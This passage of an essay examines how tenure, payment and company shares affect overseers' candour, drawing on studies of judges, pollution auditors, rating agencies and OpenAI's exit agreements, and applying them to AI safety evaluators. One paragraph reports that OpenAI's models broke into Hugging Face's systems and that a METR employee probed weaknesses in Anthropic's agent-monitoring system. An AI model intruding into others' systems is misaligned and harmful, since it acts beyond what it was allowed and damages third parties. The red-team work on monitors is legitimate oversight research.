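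These results fit Hamilton's prediction fairly well, including his point that changing who reappoints judges only changes whom they try to please. Gray's *Retention Politics in State Supreme Courts* conflicts with his view of voters. It found that politicians with power over a judge's next term swayed the judge's decisions, while voters had little or no effect. That would make sense if politicians follow a court's work closely and most voters don't. An AI company's managers are even more likely to notice an unwelcome finding, since they usually receive the overseer's report.

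### Evidence that tenure matters less

The best-known contrary study is *Professionals or Politicians* (2010), in which Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Eric Posner compared elected and appointed judges on the highest state courts. They measured independence by how readily judges disagreed with colleagues from their own party, and found elected judges no less independent by this measure. Other courts cited appointed judges' opinions more often, but elected judges wrote many more opinions, enough in the researchers' view to make up for the difference in quality.

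This is a serious objection to the view that appointment is simply better than election. It is less relevant to tenure, because many appointed state judges also need someone's approval to stay, and Shepherd's results suggest that they respond to that pressure. The measure also has a weakness for the present question, because it would count a judge who breaks with her party to please the voters as independent.

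Harvey and Yntiso (2021), in *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals*, found that an approaching re-election had no additional effect on the votes of appellate judges. They urge researchers to pay more attention to how judges are selected, since different systems may select different people. Selection could well explain some differences between states, but not why the same judge in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences later in her term.

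Judges mostly deny that the prospect of re-selection changes their votes. Timmer, a judge in Arizona, interviewed 37 sitting state supreme court justices, about a tenth of the national total. They rarely said that such pressure affected outcomes, though many admitted to worrying about it (*Judicature*, 2019). They may be right about the highest courts, where several judges decide together and have to give written reasons. But saying otherwise would have meant admitting a breach of duty, and people are bad at recognising their own bias, as the advisers in the company-valuation experiments showed. Researchers who had earlier surveyed 645 judges concluded that retention votes did shape judges' behaviour even though defeat was unlikely (cited in Huber and Gordon).

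### Is a changed ruling a less candid one?

Huber and Gordon acknowledge that the judges they studied may have been too harsh before elections or too lenient after them. Nobody knows the correct sentence for a robbery, so we can't tell from the studies whether pressure made the rulings worse. But if a judge's view of what robbers deserve stays the same throughout her term while her sentences get harsher before an election, some of those sentences must misstate her view, which is a failure of candour.

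A knowing adjustment explains this pattern more naturally than a sincere change of view. It would be strange for a judge to sincerely become tougher on crime over four years and relax as soon as her seat was safe, while the judge next door did the same on a different schedule. If so, the effect of the pressure on these judges was closer to silence than to bias, and protection from removal is best suited to preventing silence.

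Even if elected judges should listen to the public, that would not explain why their sentences get longer as elections approach. A judge who thought she owed the public longer sentences would owe them in the first year of her term as well. Berdejó and Yuchtman cite surveys from 1972 to 2006 in which 83% of Americans said their local courts were not harsh enough, but the public's view also depends on how much it knows. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment in which almost all the people who read a newspaper report of a sentence wanted a harsher one, while far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings thought it too lenient. Judges who yielded to voters were often yielding to people who knew less about the case than they did.

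Judges freed from this pressure can rule according to their own opinions, which may be prejudiced or wrong. The studies support the claim that security makes rulings more candid, but whether it also makes them more accurate depends on who the judges are.

### What tenure leaves open

A judge who can't be dismissed may still want a better post. In Japan, lower-court judges serve ten-year terms that the authorities nearly always renew, but a central office of the judiciary moves them to a new court every few years. Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen studied these careers in *Measuring Judicial Independence* (2003) and found that judges who had ruled against the government in politically charged cases, for example by declaring Japan's armed forces unconstitutional, tended to receive less attractive postings afterwards, such as small branch courts. Scholars disagree about whether politicians caused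 this or senior judges were enforcing their own views. The careers show that the penalty existed, but it is harder to know how many judges changed a ruling to avoid it.

Supreme Court judges in India have strong protection from removal until they must retire at 65, but many then want another job, and the government has attractive ones to give. Madhav Aney, Shubhankar Dam and Giovanni Ko examined the court's cases involving the government from 1999 to 2014 in *Jobs for Justice(s)* (2021). They relied on two factors that judges could hardly control: the court assigned cases more or less at random, and a judge's date of birth determined whether she would retire long enough before the next election for the current government to reward her. Judges who could hope for a reward were more likely to write judgments in the government's favour in politically important cases. Those who wrote such judgments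 were more likely to get a prestigious job afterwards.

Judges in Shepherd's American data stopped favouring the government in their last term before retirement, whereas judges in India were tempted to favour it as retirement approached. A last term seems to free people only if they have nothing more to hope for from the party they are judging. Giving AI evaluators a single long, non-renewable term would therefore accomplish little if they expected to join a developer afterwards.

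### From the courtroom to the AI company

AI overseers have the same reasons as judges to fear for their jobs, so similar pressure probably affects them too. Reassignment could work on them as the postings did on Japanese judges. A company can promise never to dismiss its safety researchers and still move a troublesome one to a project where she will find nothing embarrassing, so protection would have to cover her assignment as well as her employment.

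The size of the effect is much harder to transfer from judges to evaluators. A judge has to decide every case, so pressure can only influence how she decides, whereas an evaluator can leave out a finding or never run the test that would have produced it. The sentencing studies don't estimate how often people stay silent when nobody has asked them the question.

A judge's ruling also takes effect unless a higher court overturns it, whereas most AI evaluators only advise. In the simple model of speaking up, a judge's chance of changing the outcome is close to 100%. An evaluator with a 5% chance and the same expected loss would have to care roughly twenty times as much about the outcome before she spoke up. Threats that only bias a judge's rulings might therefore keep an evaluator from speaking up at all.

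Courts can order the parties to produce evidence, and the government can't keep a case away from a judge because it disliked her last ruling. Evaluators who need a developer's permission to examine its model have neither advantage. Hamilton considered courts weak because they controlled neither the army nor money and had only their judgment. An outside evaluator with lifetime tenure but no access to the model would be weaker still, because it would have nothing on which to base a judgment.

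The rule against cutting judges' pay would also protect AI company staff less than it protects judges, because it covers only salary and these employees hold much of their wealth in shares. American federal judges have secure salaries, but they still have to withdraw from a case if they own even one share in one of the parties.

Lifetime tenure is easier to accept for judges than for AI evaluators because judges usually have to give reasons in public and a higher court can correct their mistakes. A protected evaluator who wrote poor confidential reports might go unnoticed for years. Confidentiality also makes pressure on evaluators harder to detect. Huber and Gordon could match each criminal sentence with the date of the judge's next election, but outsiders rarely know whether an evaluator was waiting for a new contract, or for shares to vest, when she signed a safety report.

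## Who pays the overseer: auditors and outside AI evaluators

An evaluator who hopes for another contract has reason to please the company she is judging even if no one threatens her, because the company chose her, pays her, and can hire someone else next year without giving a reason. This is a clear case of payer dependence. Voters who want to remove a judge have to do it in a public election, but a company can drop an evaluator without leaving any public record.

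Letting companies hire their own evaluators can distort results even when every evaluator is candid. Suppose five competent evaluators honestly disagree about how dangerous a company's models are, and the company hires the one with the mildest reputation. The public sees only the mildest of five honest opinions. If other companies choose the same way, the strict evaluators eventually run out of work. Protection from dismissal wouldn't prevent this, because nobody has been fired over a report. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get the top grade for a package of mortgages from one credit rating agency went to another that would give it.

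### The Gujarat experiment

It is usually hard to tell how much an auditor's dependence on its payer matters, because nobody knows what a fully honest auditor would have written. Factory pollution is an exception, since someone else can measure the same chimney again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used such repeat measurements in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India.

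Since 1996, many of Gujarat's dirtier plants have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures a set of pollutants and reports to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile factory, and people in the trade told researchers that a report could be had for as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

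The researchers took 473 plants and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
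- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limits, but only 56% of the engineers' were.

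The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, but they did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, a suspiciously high share compared with the engineers' 14%.

The same audit firms reported differently under the new rules, so honest auditors had not simply replaced dishonest ones. Nine firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, they found that its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pollutant within the limit under the new rules. A comparison that also accounted for the engineers' readings pointed the same way but was less certain. These firms evidently knew how to audit accurately and did so more often when the terms of the job changed.

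Some of the auditors under the old rules must have known that their numbers were false, so the problem was silence more than bias. But an auditor who is paid a low fee may never take a sample, and so may not know about the pollution at all. The regulator is then no better informed than if the auditor had found the pollution and hidden it. An AI evaluator with a small budget and a week to test a model may likewise miss problems without deciding to conceal anything.

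About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed the plants again and found that those under the new rules had cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This makes sense because an honest report was likely to bring a penalty only when pollution was far above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was slightly above the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

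### How much of this was the payer?

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditors, because auditors at those plants also faced re-measurements and received a higher fee and, eventually, a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would be useless alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Without re-measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

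Reported pollution was higher under the new rules from the first season, a year before the bonus began, so the other three changes must together have had some effect. It then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started, which suggests that paying for accuracy also helped, though the researchers couldn't randomise the timing. Auditors at plants under the old rules also became more accurate if engineers had recently re-checked another plant they audited, so the fear of being caught seems to matter even when the client still pays.

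The Gujarat study supports a package in which the client no longer controls the choice of auditor or the fee, and somebody checks the auditor's work. It doesn't prove that central payment alone makes auditors honest. After the study, the regulator adopted much of this package. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the regulator began to require random assignment and double-checking of auditors, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it also began to require a predetermined fee.

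### When a rating agency changed its payer

A change in who paid the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) comes closer to isolating the payer's effect. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until 1974, investors paid S&P for its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

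S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Because the rise is measured against Moody's ratings, it can't be explained by bonds in general having become safer. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the issuer probably paid a larger fee or had more to gain from a good grade, as one would expect if the agency was trying to please its new customers.

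But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and finds that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. The companies they rated more optimistically also went on to earn higher profits. Its explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. If so, S&P's ratings may have been too harsh when investors paid for them, because the agency knew too little.

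The two studies agree that S&P's judgments changed when its payer changed, but disagree about whether they got worse. In AI, too, the developer holds most of the information, so an evaluator who breaks off relations with developers to protect her independence could have less to report. Ideally, she would get the information without relying on the developer's goodwill, which usually requires a legal right of access.

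A judgment can also be biased when its users pay for it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings leaned towards what a paying investor would want, given the investor's position in the company. Scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the bias. An insurer or a government that paid for AI evaluations would also have preferences, but an evaluator might find it easier to disappoint any one payer if it had several who wanted different answers.

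### The rules for financial auditors after Enron

American companies still pay the auditors who check their accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC tightened rule 2-01, which contains its independence standard for auditors. These rules leave the payer in place and try to limit the damage:

- A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, hires the auditor and sets the fee.
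- Auditors who work on a company's accounts may not own its shares, and neither may their immediate families.
- An audit firm may not sell its audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping or valuations.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years.
- If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client without waiting about a year, the firm generally can't continue as its auditor.

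The act also created a non-profit body that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to go further and make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress declined.

The evidence that each rule works is patchy. The ban on owning clients' shares is hard to test because American auditors were already subject to one long before Enron, so there is no obvious group of shareholding auditors to compare with the rest. Two well-known 2002 studies of side services had differing results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought a lot of non-audit work from their auditor. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors with large fees from such work were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

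Partner rotation has somewhat better support. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied audits in China and found that auditors made companies correct their accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. Partners apparently take more care when they know a colleague will soon go through their files. This resembles the effect of the engineers in Gujarat and suggests that rotation may work largely as a form of checking.

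Menon and Williams (2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm among their officers or directors had more unusual accounting adjustments. That is a reason to worry about audit partners moving to companies their firm audits, but it doesn't show that a one-year waiting period solves the problem.

False reports were common in Gujarat even though its old rules made plants change audit firms after three years, which is stricter than the American rule. Rotation alone may not keep auditors honest, because an auditor who has to leave one plant can use a reputation for leniency to win work at another.

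### Who pays AI evaluators, and who lets them in

Outside AI evaluators often depend less on money from the companies they assess than financial auditors do. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, started out on philanthropic grants. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support a large field. It proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. Evaluators would then depend less on any single developer, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole.

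Developers can also supply evaluators with things besides money, such as models and computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, whereas a company can withdraw free use of its models or computers. Across twelve African evaluation projects, the paper found that evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the resources had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts being able to continue without a provider's approval as part of independence. The finding still fits METR, which depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

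Two recent investigations show how much the terms of access matter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. These restrictions could limit what they reported even without any pressure on their judgment.

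The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also agreed with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to build up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues point out that Anthropic has promised only "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which leaves much open to dispute. They add that tension over what evaluators may publish had already arisen by October.

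Government institutes mostly depend on developers' consent too, but the European Commission has legal power to examine models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, describes draft rules that spell out this power. They would cover a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. A regulator with these powers doesn't have to stay on good terms with a developer to see its models.

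### Proposed terms for AI evaluators

AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need enough access, computing power and time, and they must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. Kalkar and colleagues also take their rule against evaluators with shares in the company from AEF-1. These conditions protect an evaluator once she has the job, but they do less to stop a developer from choosing the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

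Brundage and colleagues address that choice with standard contract terms that would make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want compulsory disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit organisation's accreditation. They leave the question of payment open, so their plan's success would depend heavily on how strict this body was.

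Charnock and colleagues focus on the contract for evaluators who work inside a company. The evaluator should get any information she asks for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. She should publish a detailed report at least every three months and have the final say over its text. The developer could remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely embarrass it, and she would state whether the cuts affected her conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board. These terms would make it harder to silence the evaluator, since readers would know when something important was missing.

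These terms have a great advantage in that companies could adopt them immediately. But evaluators who work in a developer's offices for months will get to know its staff, and the experiments on auditors suggest that working for one side is enough to bias someone's judgment. The right to publish doesn't help if an evaluator has come to share the developer's view of what is worth reporting.

Kalkar and colleagues' plan goes furthest in removing the client's influence. Companies would have to pay into a fund, and an independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict or lacked qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, never for a favourable result or for the number of faults found. It would also reserve money for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies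 nor the original evaluator could block. Evaluators could not sell the companies advice on fixing the problems they found.

Parts of this have precedents. American drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their medicines, and they can't take an application to a more lenient reviewer. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that hears appeals against its decisions to remove posts. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, so a separate legal entity doesn't end the board's dependence on Meta if the money eventually runs out. That is why Kalkar and colleagues want the fees to be compulsory.

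The main drawback is that most of the necessary institutions don't exist yet, and creating them would take legislation. The administrator would also become the evaluators' most important customer. If it disliked alarming reports, perhaps because the government did, evaluators would soon learn to please it instead.

### What Illinois requires

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. AVERI, which Miles Brundage leads, endorsed the bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise.

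The Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audit fee is an exception, but it may not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it. The law also gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

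The right to information is an improvement on voluntary testing. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year even if fees can't depend on the result. Auditors in Gujarat knew they could be replaced in this way, even without a contract clause about it.

| Gujarat's new rules | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | An independent administrator chooses evaluators on merit, with some rotation | The developer hires its auditor |
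| A central pool paid a flat fee | Compulsory company fees go into a pool, which pays for completed stages | The developer pays, but the fee may not depend on the result |
| Engineers re-measured a fifth of readings | An oversight body reviews random and high-risk evaluations | The auditor must follow accepted auditing standards |
| Accurate auditors earned a bonus | Evaluators with good reviews get more work | The auditor must show competence |

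An accuracy bonus would be hard to copy because evaluators have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to help with an attack, whereas the engineers in Gujarat could measure the same smoke. A second team could still repeat some of the tests and check whether the first had left anything out. That would catch omissions and careless work more reliably than errors of judgment that both teams shared.

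### Are there enough experts?

The usual objection to strict rules is that too few people can do this work. Kalkar and colleagues agree that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies and their contractors. The investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of the shortage, since the investigators had so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A ban on shareholders or a long waiting period might have made the report more independent but considerably worse if it had kept even one or two experienced people off such a small team.

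This is a good argument against bans on shareholders and recent employees, which shrink the pool of evaluators, but a poor one against changing who chooses and pays an evaluator, which doesn't disqualify anyone. Gujarat got more accurate reports from audit firms already in the market, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed, probably because it paid better. An AI evaluation fund could likewise attract people by offering steady work at decent pay.

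A rule that excludes people can apply most strictly to those with the most influence, such as whoever signs the report. Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations combine their expertise under one that remains responsible for the result. A specialist who holds shares could also explain how a system works without having a say in the verdict, although she might still leave out something inconvenient. Requiring holders to sell their shares would be easier once the shares trade publicly and the holders are free to sell.

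A shortage of qualified evaluators is a more serious problem for random assignment. Thirty-four audit firms took part in the second year in Gujarat, but for some AI risks there may be only two or three organisations capable of a competent evaluation. An administrator would have little to randomise, and a developer could easily guess which evaluator was coming. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work, and that time would be wasted if the evaluator changed every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields like this. An evaluator with a fixed three-year assignment, for example, could report bad news in the first year without worrying about whether the developer would invite her back for the second.

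## Company shares: price exposure, vesting and forfeiture

Someone other than the developer can choose and pay an outside evaluator, but the developer employs its own safety researchers and usually gives them much of their pay in company shares. Financial auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, and Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no stake in the company, but no similar rule covers the staff who test its models.

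### What an overseer's shares put at risk

Shares can make an unwelcome report costly to an overseer in several ways. The simplest is price exposure. If her report delays a product and the share price falls, she loses money even if nobody at the company is angry with her.

Vesting makes dismissal much more expensive for an overseer, because she forfeits her unvested shares. Companies use vesting mainly to keep people from leaving, and she would forfeit just as many shares if she resigned in protest.

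Forfeiture, which the press often calls a clawback, means that the company cancels shares that have already vested. A private company can achieve nearly the same effect by barring an overseer from selling her shares, since she has few other ways to turn them into money.

A hypothetical overseer with $3 million in vested shares and $2 million in unvested ones is deciding whether to report that a model isn't safe to release. If the report delays the release and the share price falls by 2%, she loses $100,000. A 20% chance of being dismissed and forfeiting her unvested shares adds an expected loss of $400,000. A 10% chance that the company cancels her vested shares adds another $300,000. The total is $800,000, or about $786,000 if the risks are independent and the price fall is counted only on the shares she keeps.

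The price falls only if the company acts on her report. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of that, her expected loss from the price fall is $5,000, but she risks dismissal and forfeiture even if the company ignores the report. A director with the deciding vote on the release would have to count the full $100,000. Price exposure is therefore a reason for silence mainly for people who can stop a release, while dismissal and forfeiture matter most to those who can't. Price exposure may still bias both groups, because people can hope that a model is safe without calculating what they would lose if it weren't.

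A 2% fall would also be a lot for one report to cause. At Anthropic's valuation in November, it would have meant $30 billion.

Different remedies remove different parts of the $800,000:

| Change | Price fall | Dismissal | Forfeiture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| She sells her vested shares | $40,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $440,000 |
| The company gives up its power to cancel vested shares | $100,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
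| Unvested shares vest at once if the company dismisses her | $100,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| The company replaces all her shares with cash, on the same schedule | $0 | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |

Paying her in cash only partly protects her, because the company can still withhold money it hasn't yet paid. Combining cash with immediate vesting on dismissal would remove all the losses in the table, though she would still lose her salary. The company would presumably want an exception for dismissals for serious misconduct, and someone would then have to decide what counts as serious misconduct.

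### The OpenAI exit agreements

Vested shares are supposed to belong to the employee, but until May 2024 OpenAI threatened in writing to take them from departing employees. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published on the news site Vox, revealed that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all of their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

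Agreements not to criticise a former employer are common in Silicon Valley, but they don't usually put vested equity at stake. A California employment lawyer called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

According to documents that former employees leaked to Vox, OpenAI's equity took the form of units in a holding company. A separation letter told departing employees that to keep their vested units, they had to sign a release of claims, giving up the right to sue, within 60 days. The release that OpenAI then sent them also contained a lifelong ban on criticizing the company. In at least two cases, OpenAI gave them only seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer. In return for signing, OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned.

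One former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he couldn't take part in future tender offers. He would still own the units, but because OpenAI was private, he might have been unable to sell them for years.

The holding company's incorporation documents gave OpenAI full discretion over who could sell in a tender offer and let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. This second power was more dangerous than the exit agreement for overseers still at the company, because OpenAI could use it even if they had broken no promise. If the invented overseer had worked there, her dismissal could have put all $5 million at risk.

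Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, is the best-known person who refused to sign. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly once AI became about as capable as people. According to Time, the equity at stake was worth about $2 million, and he estimated it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he was hired.

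After Piper's article appeared on 17 May, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources saw this as a change of policy. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have.

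Vox then published incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 with Altman's signature. According to Gizmodo, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon had signed a separation letter with the 60-day rule, and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had signed the agreement that banned criticism. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Lightcap's signature appeared on a document with similar language as late as 29 April.

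The power to cancel equity was in the holding company's founding documents, which Altman signed, so it is hard to blame the threat on a careless personnel department. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents.

OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes OpenAI's message to former staff, in which the company promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. If OpenAI keeps that promise, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign cost him no vested units, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

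According to Quartz, OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. This exception could matter a good deal, because senior people are more likely to have negotiated such terms and tend to know more.

The reversal was less clear about selling shares. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor more than someone who had criticised the company. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to the company about its protections for whistleblowers and asked whether the federal government needed to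 step in, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

### What an unused threat does

No former OpenAI employee is known to have lost vested equity under these rules. This is weak evidence that the rules were harmless, because a threat doesn't have to be carried out if everyone complies, as Huber and Gordon point out about elections and judges. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that over 500 people may have signed such agreements. At the time of its publication, only five of them had publicly reported being released. The estimate is based on an incomplete list of former staff and doesn't measure how many people held something back.

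Some people on the list had moved to senior posts at the American and British AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research. An official at one of the institutes might have been evaluating OpenAI's models while OpenAI could still threaten her equity, worth more than many years of her government salary. Neither her new employer nor the public would have known, because she couldn't mention the agreement.

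Many conscientious people would sign such an agreement, because they wouldn't yet know what it would keep them from saying. When the hypothetical overseer leaves, she can keep $3 million by giving up the right to criticise a company about which she may have nothing important to say. But two years later she might learn something alarming, or see the company deny a problem she remembers well, and speaking would then put the whole $3 million at risk.

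The secrecy made this worse, because outsiders who didn't know about the agreements could easily mistake former employees' silence for satisfaction instead of treating it as uninformative. One proposed solution, the "canary" in the article's title, is for people to post a dated statement that they are not under any secret agreement and to take it down if they ever sign one. This works best if most people in the field do it, because otherwise a missing statement may only mean that someone never wrote one.

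The threat did not silence everyone. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, at first announced his departure with the words "I resigned". Piper reports that within days he explained he was worried that the company was moving away from a safety-focused culture.

OpenAI's reversal offers a rough test of how much the threat had suppressed. If many former employees had been keeping quiet about grave safety problems, one might expect many disclosures in the months that followed. Kokotajlo did join other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in an open letter, but as Time describes it, the letter was mostly about AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight and the protection that employees needed in order to speak. Perhaps there was little else to disclose, or the most serious information was still confidential, or people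 with unsold equity didn't trust the company's promise. It would help to count the released employees' public statements before and after May 2024, especially if they were compared with those of former staff at companies that had never made such a threat.

### The rules now

OpenAI's former employees still rely on the 2024 promise not to cancel vested equity, and at least one has since felt free to say things that could lower the share price. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) includes an interview with Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. Ho held about $700,000 in shares that he couldn't sell until the company went public and a further waiting period ended. He still said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and that the share price could plausibly fall by 50%, which would cost him $350,000.

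However, Ho had another interest, because he was starting a business to sell AI companies training data for tasks that need judgment. One of his criticisms was that their models were bad at such tasks. His warning was also about profits, not safety, so it was probably less likely to provoke a regulator or delay a release.

An Anthropic co-founder said in 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. It did include them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company began removing them that June and allowed people who had signed one to say so. The co-founder said some of the old agreements were unclear about whether employees could mention them. A former employee disputed this, saying his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal its existence.

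Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its staff can sell vested shares on the stock market as the restrictions on early sales expire. A listing removes much of a company's power to punish critics by excluding them from tender offers. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta were already in this position, because Alphabet and Meta have been public for many years. They probably also have less price exposure to any one model, because both companies earn a lot from advertising.

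A stock market listing does not remove vesting conditions, and none of these companies is known to let safety staff keep unvested shares if it dismisses them after an unwelcome report.

### Taking shares back for misconduct

Banning every kind of forfeiture would go too far. Banks also cancel or reclaim pay, but usually because someone behaved badly or took reckless risks. After Wells Fargo admitted in 2016 that its employees had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission, its board took back more than $100 million from the chief executive and the head of the retail bank. From 2015, British regulators required banks to be able to reclaim a bonus for at least seven years, for example after misconduct or a serious failure of risk management.

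Companies listed in the United States must also recover some bonuses from top executives if the profits used to calculate them were reported incorrectly, even if the executives weren't at fault. But the rule concerns pay that depends on financial results, so it wouldn't apply to an executive who hid a failed safety test while the accounts were accurate.

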